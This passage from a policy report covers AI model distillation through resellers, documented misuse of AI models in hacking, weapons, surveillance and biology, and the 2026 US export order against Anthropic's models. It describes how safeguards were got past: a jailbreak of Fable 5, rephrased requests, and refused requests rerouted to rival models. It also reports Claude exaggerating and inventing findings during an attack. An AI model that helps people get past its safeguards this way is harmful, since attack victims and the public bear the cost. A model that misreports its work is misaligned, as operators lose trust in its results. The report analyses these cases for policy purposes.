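Anthropic's own defences have milder drawbacks. Claude now gives a summary instead of its internal reasoning, so a programmer has less information for working out why it made a mistake. Another change stops new accounts from editing the earlier parts of a conversation that contains hidden reasoning, which a few developers presumably did for good reasons.

Developers have more reason to publicize copying through queries than theft, because losing weights makes a developer look careless, while being copied suggests that its models are good. Anthropic supports export controls, and in February it presented distillation as a reason to keep them, arguing that copying on this scale itself takes advanced chips. It also said that distillation explained a significant part of the Chinese laboratories' progress, which would make the controls look more effective than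 the small gap between the models suggests. These incentives don't make the accusations false, but they are a reason to want evidence that outsiders can check. The legal status of answers sent abroad is unsettled, and it came up in the dispute over the order against Anthropic in June 2026, which a later section covers.

A company loses future sales if a rival distils its model. The public can also be harmed, because the rival may not add comparable safeguards to the capable model it produces. The company has no reason to consider that harm when it decides how easy signing up should be.

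### Resold access

Most of the alleged distillation went through resellers, which Chinese users call "transfer stations". They open large numbers of accounts, often with false identities or stolen cards, and sell access to people in places the provider doesn't serve. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with ordinary customers' requests so that no single account looked unusual. Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours.

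Resellers can also sell users' conversations with a model. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors, and that MiniMax set up its own reselling service through a shell company, apparently to collect such transcripts. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this route harder to block than direct querying. The provider sees only a user asking ordinary questions, and the copying happens later on someone else's computer.

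Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek resold access to Claude by passing it some of their customers' requests and returning its answers as their own models' work. Anthropic says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days. The customers included a user analysing surveillance footage of one person, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, and an IT worker handling data from a Russian defence agency. If the allegation is right, people who had chosen a Chinese model, perhaps to keep their data away from Americans, were unknowingly sending it to an American company, and the practice made the Chinese products look better than they were.

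A reseller's accounts look like growth to the provider, at least while their payments go through. Verifying every customer costs money and drives away some honest ones, especially people who lack the right documents or have good reasons for privacy. The owners of stolen cards and keys lose money, people who use resellers lose control of their conversations, and the people a barred customer attacks lose the most, as the next section describes. Anthropic compromises by demanding proof of identity only when an account shows signs of resale or of use from a barred country, and by tracing groups of accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning accounts one by one. Most customers therefore avoid the identity check, but careful resellers will try to hide the signs that trigger it.

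If only one provider tightens its checks, the problem may mostly move to a competitor. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to distil Fable's hacking skills in mid-2026 and gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which they judged to have weaker protection. CoCom's members had the same difficulty with machine tools, but they at least had a common list and a veto.

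## What hostile users have done with AI models, 2024–2026

A hostile user who gains access to a closed model, or downloads an open one, does extra damage only if the model lets them do something they could not have done as well without it. Researchers call this added ability *uplift*. It matters for the decision rule in the first section because harm that somebody would have caused anyway does not count against selling.

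Uplift is hard to measure because a company that reads an attacker's conversations with its model can see what the model did, but not how well the attacker would have done with ordinary tools or a rival's model. Experiments can compare people with and without AI, and the most useful one so far is in laboratory biology. For hacking, weapons and surveillance, most of the evidence comes from companies' accounts of their own customers and from government warnings that give few numbers.

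### State hackers

In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft reported that hackers linked to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea had used OpenAI's models to research targets, translate documents and fix code. OpenAI thought the models gave them little they could not get from public tools. In January 2025, Google similarly found that state hackers using its Gemini models saved time but gained no new abilities.

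AI had a much larger role in the campaign described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins and estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

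If people did only 10 to 20 percent of the work, the same staff could in principle attack five to ten times as many targets. The real gain was probably much smaller. Claude exaggerated some findings and invented others, so the operators had to check its results. The group also relied mainly on standard open-source hacking tools, which already automate much of the work.

Many security experts were unimpressed by Anthropic's report on an AI cyberattack. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes one who called it "a marketing stunt". Critics also complained that Anthropic had published no *indicators of compromise*, the traces that defenders use to look for the same attackers in their own networks. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a worried US senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture"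 were manipulating him.

The complaint about missing evidence was fair, because nobody outside the company could check the figure of 80 to 90 percent. Later attacks have weakened another objection, raised by some of the researchers cited in *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, that AI agents could not yet carry out tasks with many steps without human help. In October 2026, Microsoft reported that AI agents run by Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, had tried to sign in to the cloud systems of more than 2,250 organisations. In several attacks, the group gained extensive access within three hours of first targeting the victim. The security company CrowdStrike found that another China-based group had targeted more than 200 organisations and planted malicious software at nine of them. *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous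 AI to Attack Government* (Khandelwal, 2026) describes both cases and notes that people still chose the targets.

A Russian case has better outside support than the 2025 campaign. In September 2026, Anthropic described a group whose methods and targets matched those of Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, and stole the full development software for a drone's vision system. Microsoft had published its own account of part of this activity in July. Defenders used to slow such groups down by learning to recognise their tools, which forced the hackers to build new ones. This group had AI do most of the rebuilding. Russian intelligence could already steal secrets without Claude, so the AI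 mainly made the work faster.

The uplift may have been larger for a Chinese-speaking group in Changsha that included two undergraduates. Anthropic says the group targeted about 50 organisations and, in one month, found more than a dozen possible, previously unreported flaws in network equipment. Finding such flaws is usually specialist work, but one of the students had already interned at a security company, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of the possible flaws were real.

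### Weapons and surveillance

Militaries have used commercial models and adapted open ones. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Sciences, had turned Meta's Llama into a military question-answering tool called ChatBIT. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company could not withdraw the model. The published research did not show that any army unit used the tool.

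Anthropic's September 2026 report gives more detail about what users with military or security connections wanted from Claude.

| User, as Anthropic describes them | What Claude helped with | How far the work got |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher linked to the Academy of Military Sciences | Software for planning attacks on air defences | Twelve versions, with a default scenario of 12 targets in Taiwan |
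| Person associated with a Chinese arms manufacturer | An anti-torpedo system | A proposal of over 200 pages and parts of the control software |
| Freelance team in Russia | Attack drones that could select human targets without approval | Simulations, with some code loaded onto real circuit boards |
| Iran-linked user | Tracking US naval forces from public sources | Targeting handbooks, with no reported attack based on them |
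| Weapons team in northern Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | A test launch that apparently failed |
| Consultant working with Mali's state intelligence service | Surveillance of about 25 million SIM cards | Deployed |

The weapons developers already had the relevant expertise and hardware, and they used Claude mostly for programming and technical writing. China has plenty of programmers and technical writers, so Claude probably saved its researchers a few months at most. The same help could matter more to a small team that can't hire people to do this work.

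Mali's government came to power through military coups, which makes it unstable in this report's sense. It got a national surveillance system from what Anthropic believes was a single independent consultant, who used Claude for most of the engineering. The system can produce a file on any phone number without a court order. Governments have usually bought such systems from specialist companies, and a licensing office can block those sales. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but the finished system runs on local computers with a local model, so the ban did not affect it.

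### Armed groups

The Yemeni team is the only possible armed group that Anthropic's report describes in detail. The company does not name the group. The Houthi movement, which controls most of northern Yemen, was firing missiles and drones, many of them based on Iranian designs, long before Claude could write guidance software. The team ran several copies of Claude at once, one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the team's requests, but not all. Within hours of the failed launch, the team was asking Claude what had gone wrong. It had also built simulation tools that work offline, which it would have kept after losing its accounts.

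This shows that such a team found Claude useful, but not that Claude brought the team closer to a working missile. Anthropic says it could see little of the wider programme.

The public evidence on lone attackers is similarly limited. In January 2025, a man blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said the information he received was already public and came with warnings. He was a serving Special Forces soldier, so he may have learned very little from the model.

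When a group runs an open model on its own computers, no provider can see its conversations. The lack of documented cases is therefore only weak evidence that armed groups aren't using AI.

### Criminals

The criminals Anthropic has documented best are suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. One of them broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking activist used access keys stolen from Anthropic's paying customers to attack European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist stole about 140,000 records, which included people's political opinions. Anthropic thinks campaigns like these would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it is more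 believable for one activist than for an intelligence service.

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, which it blamed on freely available attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC did not think the attacks were novel. They exploited known weaknesses with tools that a typical attacker could already get, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. They were also easy to detect, though attacks using later software may be less so.

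Attacks can do much more harm without being novel if they become cheaper to carry out. Suppose, as an invented example, that a break-in has a 1 percent chance of earning a criminal $50,000, so an attempt is worth $500 on average. If each attempt takes $2,000 of skilled labour, the criminal will leave that target alone. If an AI agent can do the work for $20, the target becomes worth attacking, along with thousands like it. Small organisations that were never worth a skilled hacker's time would lose the most.

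*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) reported that three weeks before the NCSC's finding, officials had said attacks were not yet rising in line with the number of software flaws AI was uncovering. Both statements may be right, since the autumn's attackers mostly used old weaknesses.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 a day, roughly eight times the spring rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but nobody has published what share do. The number of reports can also overstate the number of break-ins, because one break-in at a shared supplier can lead many of its customers to file reports.

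The FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on December 5, that AI-assisted campaigns had been under way around the world since at least October, with governments and police forces among the targets. The bureau did not name the attackers or the American agencies targeted (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. Khandelwal notes that CISA gave no total and did not separate attempts from successful break-ins.

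The FBI's warning mostly concerned ARTEX, the open-source program that both Chinese groups had used. Its developers released it in July 2026 so that organisations could test their own defences, and attackers were using it within weeks. The code-sharing site GitHub no longer carried it after October 8, but copies kept spreading. A search of internet data up to late November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, 90 percent of which had first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belonged to legitimate researchers.

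These agencies deal with victims and don't sell AI models, so their agreement is good evidence that AI-assisted attacks rose sharply in late 2026. But they have published too little to show how many attacks succeeded, or how many would have happened without AI.

The NCSC's remarks about novelty may also soon be out of date. On December 1, the agency's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned all organisations to reconsider their risks. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. Criminals in the autumn were mostly using cheaper models. None of the hacking cases in Anthropic's September report involved the company's strongest models either. The next section describes the dispute over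 how much one of those models, Fable 5, would have added.

### Biology

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with AI models or with the internet but no AI. In a real laboratory in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. About 5.2 percent of the AI group completed a core set of the tasks, the study's main measure, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group.

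Chance could easily produce a difference that small. But those percentages represent only about nine successful people, so the trial could also have missed a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would make AI a hindrance, to 2.62.

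The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists. Laboratory work takes manual skill, which a chatbot could do little to provide. The result is weaker evidence about December 2026, because models have improved a lot since the trial. It is also no evidence about trained scientists, who already have the manual skills and might gain more from a model that helps them plan experiments.

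Developers have become less confident about this second group. Anthropic says that its 2025 models were clearly too weak to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer give that assurance. The September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached Anthropic's lower risk threshold, which covers known chemical and biological weapons. In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2, a stronger model for approved users, had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers new chemical and biological weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic is rating its own products, and it has a commercial reason to find them safe enough to sell and a reputational reason to look careful.

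Anthropic's September report also describes five groups of biologists who gained access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. In one case, Anthropic's safeguards blocked a request for help with a proposal to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity, in work planned for a military research institute. The researchers used a reseller's platform, which began sending a rival model the requests that Claude would refuse. Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, calls this a reminder that one laboratory's safety rules have limits. In another case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on bird flu, but the safeguards confined the work to weak models, which Anthropic judged gave mostly clerical help.

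The people in all five groups were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. The same experiments could help with vaccines, which makes it hard to decide what a model should refuse. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of use by institutions in hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic concludes that the cases don't show an imminent biological threat, but that state-linked researchers routinely get around its restrictions for work that could have military uses.

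### How far to trust the companies

Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic, mainly because it publishes long reports. Claude is not necessarily the model that attackers use most. A company that doesn't look for misuse would have none to report, even if it had several popular products.

For some questions, no source is better than the provider, which holds the conversations and can see a weapons programme while the work is still on somebody's screen. United Nations inspectors usually have to wait until there is wreckage to examine. The provider can also see what its model refused, and Anthropic has admitted to embarrassing failures. In one Chinese surveillance case, Claude refused a police academy student's request for a report, but when the student rephrased it, Claude produced guidance that named ten citizens for the authorities to control.

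But the reports cover only misuse that the company noticed and chose to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable it has found and aren't typical. Careful users and people who use only open models are less likely to appear. A provider also sees only part of an operation and may not know whether a weapon ever worked, since users may take the work to another model or stop using the provider's model before they act.

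Anthropic also stood to gain from the publicity, as it did with its accusations of distillation. According to WDBO, the September report came out while the company was planning to go public, and two days after one of its researchers announced that he was resigning over safety. A story about catching spies and missile builders who want to use Claude advertises both the model's abilities and the company's safeguards. Cases that somebody else has confirmed, such as the Russian espionage campaign, therefore deserve more weight than estimates of how much work the AI did.

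### What defenders have gained

Defenders use the same models, and the number of flaws they fix is a partial measure of the benefit. In November 2026 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the software that runs most of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. If a flaw is fixed before attackers find it, neither spies nor criminals can use it against anyone who installs the update. Defenders also use AI to investigate attacks, and Anthropic's staff used Claude to analyse the 2025 espionage campaign.

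The attacks that this prevented are much harder to count, and a fix doesn't protect a hospital that hasn't installed it. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. An attacker can let an agent try things on somebody else's network and lose little if it makes a mistake. If a defender gives an agent the same freedom, it might shut down a payroll system or lock doctors out of patient records. Chismon expected attacks to grow as automated defences struggled to keep up.

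That imbalance may not last, because software makers can use AI to remove flaws before they release a product. But organisations will keep running older software for years. After the December test result, the NCSC advised them to connect fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours. A large bank might manage that, but a small hospital with one technician and a scanner that depends on an old version of Windows probably can't, even if an AI model found the flaw and wrote the fix for free.

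## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This was the first known use of export controls to cut off access to a commercial AI model. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the order 18 days later. It remains unclear whether the department had the legal power to issue it.

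### From release to shutdown and back

Anthropic had released the two models on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which approved organisations use the model to find and fix software flaws. Fable 5 was the version for everyone else, and Anthropic advertised it as a Mythos-class model made safe for general use.

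Fable's main extra protection was a set of *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and stop the model from helping with work that looks like hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set them to block many harmless requests too. With this "safety margin", a user who gets slightly past the classifiers should usually get only harmless help.

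Within three days the White House had heard of a jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the problem with the White House by telephone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then had tense calls with officials including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, which draws on Politico's reporting, the officials felt that Amazon's findings were sufficient proof, and Amodei's arguments did not persuade them.

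Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. In it, he demanded that the company apply for "an individually-validated license" before each export, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg article. That kind of licence approves a particular transaction, and BIS can take 90 days or more to process an application. A company with hundreds of millions of users could hardly apply for each foreign user, so the requirement effectively banned foreign use, although Lutnick had not banned it outright.

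In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the order extended to foreign nationals inside the United States and to its own foreign employees. An IP address shows roughly where a user is, but not the user's nationality. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that people can sign up for a hosted model without stating their nationality. Anthropic's less powerful models stayed available.

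On June 26 Lutnick partly relented. In a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex, and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change it at any time. Fable stayed off for a few more days, even though it had more safeguards than Mythos. This makes sense if officials trusted the listed users more than Fable's classifiers.

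The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Not all of Mythos's earlier users regained access immediately. Anthropic said it was still working with the government to extend access to other American and foreign partners, which suggests that officials still had a say in who received the model after the formal requirement ended.

### The government's case

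David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, gave the administration's account on X the following day. He wrote that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had got past the guardrails that separate Fable from the hacking abilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and officials "reluctantly" issued the order, which they would lift once Anthropic had dealt with the jailbreak (Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). Sacks also said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", a much more serious claim than any Anthropic accepted.

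Other officials put more weight on Anthropic's conduct. One told Politico that officials had spent hours pleading with the company to cooperate and turned to export controls only when that failed. Another blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A third said that the administration had asked Anthropic to delay the release and that the company had declined. Lawfare repeats that claim and argues that Anthropic erred by brushing off the warning about the jailbreak.

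A person close to Anthropic gave a different account, telling Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it, according to the Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Both accounts could be true if the officials who tested the model and those who wanted a delay worked in different offices. In that case, Anthropic may have had no clear way of knowing whose approval it needed.

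In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models, but he did not explain how the jailbreak would help them. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, S&P Global reported. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and later versions of Fable's safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI may have reached that view only after the order, but the view is hard to reconcile with the claim that the safeguards had failed.

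The officials also knew of alarming test results for the underlying model, Mythos. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026), intelligence agencies had run Mythos against their own networks to look for weaknesses. On June 11, the day before the order, Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that the head of the National Security Agency had described the model breaking into almost all of its classified systems within hours. An unnamed official told the Associated Press that Mythos identified flaws within hours, which did not mean that it could exploit them in that time, as SecurityWeek reported. Warner was arguing for mandatory testing before release rather than for a ban.

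The agencies' tests show what might happen if someone got past all of Fable's safeguards. They don't show that Amazon's researchers had done so, and no official has publicly linked the tests to the order. The NSA kept permission to use Mythos on classified networks, so the government clearly thought the model was useful to trusted users.

Officials made only part of the strongest argument for the order. Anthropic had held an earlier version of Mythos back from general release because of its hacking abilities, and now only the safeguards kept hundreds of millions of users from using those abilities. Because hosted access can be cut off and restored with fairly little disruption, while an attack on a power grid can't be undone, a short pause while experts examined the jailbreak could be reasonable even if the chance of a serious failure was small. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, put it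 more bluntly, writing that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it eventually.

### What the weaker models could do

Anthropic answered that the jailbreak had given nobody a new ability. It ran other models on the same material, and three identified the same flaws as Fable: its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It then tested whether other models could write the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. All eight models that it names could, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models.

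In the decision rule from the first section, s is the share of harm that would happen anyway because the user would find a substitute. These tests put s close to 1 for the reported jailbreak, so removing Fable prevented almost none of that harm. The results also nearly meet the government's test of foreign availability, since Kimi is a comparable product from a non-American source.

Anthropic ran these tests on its own product during a dispute over it, and chose which models to include. But Amazon or CAISI could repeat the tests fairly easily, and Anthropic had reason to expect that they would. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who once helped American negotiators narrow the Wassenaar controls on hacking tools, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She agreed that the jailbreak was easy, and she thought that the jailbroken Fable had done ordinary defensive work that was more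 useful to defenders than to attackers.

The tests cannot show whether somebody would soon find a worse jailbreak. Before the release, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities at once. Anthropic warned at launch that people would find narrow jailbreaks and, eventually, probably a universal one.

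The two sides therefore disagreed mostly about how much a small failure should raise the estimated chance of a large one. Suppose, as an invented example, that officials put the chance of a universal jailbreak in the next month at 1 percent. If outsiders would find a narrow jailbreak in 95 percent of models whose main defences will hold, and in all models whose main defences will not, then finding one raises the chance only to about 1.05 percent. Officials could reply that finding one within three days is more worrying. If that would happen with half of the models whose main defences will hold and all of the others, the chance rises to about 2 percent. That might justify urgent testing, but it is far from proof that the safeguards had failed.

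Anthropic also argued that if governments recalled a model over every narrow jailbreak, no leading company could release anything. Reddie, who studies security policy at Berkeley, largely agrees in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). Reddie says that no company can yet build a model that is impossible to misuse, and that a rule requiring one may be incompatible with useful models.

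Many security professionals sided with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. By June 15 about 100 people had signed it, including staff at Nvidia, Adobe, Google and Sophos. They argued that AI models had been finding flaws and producing working attack code at superhuman levels since 2025, and that it was dangerous to take the best tools away from defenders while Chinese models improved.

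The signatories went further than Anthropic by saying that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, which implies that even a complete bypass of Fable's safeguards would have added little to what attackers could already do. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits them more effectively than any other model. If so, the government had something serious to protect, though this jailbreak did not expose it.

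### Was it punishment?

The administration and Anthropic were already in court when the June order came. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported on the first night that some people saw the June order as a continuation of this dispute.

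Officials encouraged this suspicion. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. An official complained to Axios that Anthropic had asked Moussouris, whom the administration considered a "radical Democrat", to review Amazon's findings. Anthropic said GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, but the government put no export controls on that model. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy for Trump, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Either way, he found it bizarre that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would stop the British from using an American model.

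Other facts suggest that the order was not punishment. The complaint came from Amazon, which had invested in Anthropic, although it also sells its own AI products. The government had put an OpenAI model through reviews that OpenAI called unsustainable, so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure. The administration also gave way within three weeks, while Anthropic was preparing to go public, and it would have had little reason to do so if it wanted to damage the company.

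Later rulings on the Pentagon's measures are split. In August Judge Rita Lin held that they were unlawful and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she called the record the government submitted to justify them "slim". But a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington allowed the Pentagon to exclude Claude from its supply chain, and Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Neither court was deciding whether the Commerce Department acted out of spite in June. The June order probably had more than one cause. Amazon's report gave officials a real reason to worry, and their distrust of Anthropic probably made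 them quicker to use the harshest measure and slower to believe the company's explanation.

### The two provisions behind the letter

Lutnick issued the order through an is-informed letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes such letters as normally aimed at specific buyers. Nobody had used one before to restrict every foreign person.

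One of the two main provisions Lutnick cited was 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), from the part of the 2018 Export Control Reform Act on emerging technologies. It allows the Commerce Department to impose *interim controls* on an emerging technology that is essential to national security, for example by telling a person that they need a licence. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

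The power applies only to technologies that the government has identified as emerging, and the Act requires an identification process with public notice. Two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) whether the department had followed that process. Kessler testified a month later that the department's letter needed no review by other departments, but this does not explain how Fable and Mythos became an identified emerging technology three days after their release.

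The other provision, § 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it odd that Lutnick used this provision against all foreign nationals, and notes that he did not say which military intelligence uses the models would enable.

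The Commerce Department could argue that it was worried about diversion. Chinese users already reached Claude through resellers, so it could fairly say that restricting only Chinese and Russian users would have achieved little. But the same risk applies equally to Americans, who could pass a model's answers to anyone, and the order did not restrict them. A rule aimed at diversion would restrict accounts based on how they are used rather than on the nationality of the person who opened them.

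### Is answering a prompt an export?

Both provisions regulate exports, so the order also depends on whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses Fable. Lutnick's letter covered two kinds of transaction, the first of which was sending or taking the models out of the United States. When somebody in Paris uses Fable, the weights stay on the provider's servers, and only a prompt and an answer cross the border. BIS had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations.

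The second was the deemed export, which requires a *release* of technology or source code to a foreign person. BIS explained in 2016 that a release has to reveal the technology. Seeing an item briefly may not count as a release, and merely having potential access to technology does not count. A Fable user never sees the model's weights, design or source code, so the Harvard Law Review essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat an ordinary exchange with the model as a release.

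The government's best reply is that if a rival can train a copy of the model on its answers, a technique called distillation, then perhaps the answers do reveal the technology. Anthropic had itself accused Chinese companies of copying Claude this way. The essay responds by comparing the model to ordinary software. The rules on deemed exports exclude compiled programs, or *object code*, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to the source code. If handing over an entire compiled program is not a release, it is hard to see why giving users a model's answers should be.

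The comparison isn't perfect, because distillation may now be easier and more useful than recovering source code. But distillation requires a great many answers. That might justify limiting how much one customer can ask, but it is a poor reason to treat a single question about a spreadsheet as an export.

Another provision, § 734.7, excludes published software from the regulations. The essay considers this a plausible defense for Anthropic, since anybody could subscribe to Fable. It seems weaker than the other arguments, because Anthropic offered the public use of the software while keeping the software itself under its control. The exclusion fits open-weight models much better. Anthropic would also have to argue that its users never receive the model and, if that fails, that the model is already public. Lawyers can plead both in the alternative, but claiming that the model is public weakens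 the claim that users never receive it.

### Three readings of the order

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, separated three things that the order might control. He wrote on June 15, before the text of the letter was public. The Harvard Law Review essay came later and could draw on that text.

| What the order controls | Rozenshtein | Harvard Law Review essay |
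|---|---|---|
| The weights | The clearest fit, but it would reach only Anthropic's foreign employees | Access to weights is probably a release |
| Some of the answers | Arguable, if they help with items that are already controlled | Lutnick targeted the models, and named no such items |
| Any use of the models | Doubtful, since remote use has not usually counted as an export | A considerable stretch |

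The two largely agree that a foreign engineer at Anthropic who works directly with the weights has access to the technology itself, and that the Commerce Department could probably require a licence for that access. Rozenshtein warns that requiring one might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem, and in the long run would make it hard for American companies to hire foreign talent.

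They differ most over the models' answers. The regulations define technology as information necessary for, among other things, the development or use of a controlled item. Some hacking tools are controlled items, so an answer that explains how to build one may be controlled technology, and it clearly reaches the user. The essay objects that Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, and that answers nobody has requested yet are at most potential access.

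The essay's objection works against the letter Lutnick wrote, but it would work less well against a narrower one that required a licence only for answers containing controlled hacking techniques. Fable's classifiers were already meant to block those answers for everybody, so a ban on all foreign use would be justified only if the classifiers did not work, as Rozenshtein recognises. The legal question therefore still depends on the disputed jailbreak.

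Only the third reading explains why Anthropic had to cut off ordinary users, but it has the least support. The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act to remove doubt about whether export law covered remote use, and BIS avoided calling such use an export in its November rule on data centres.

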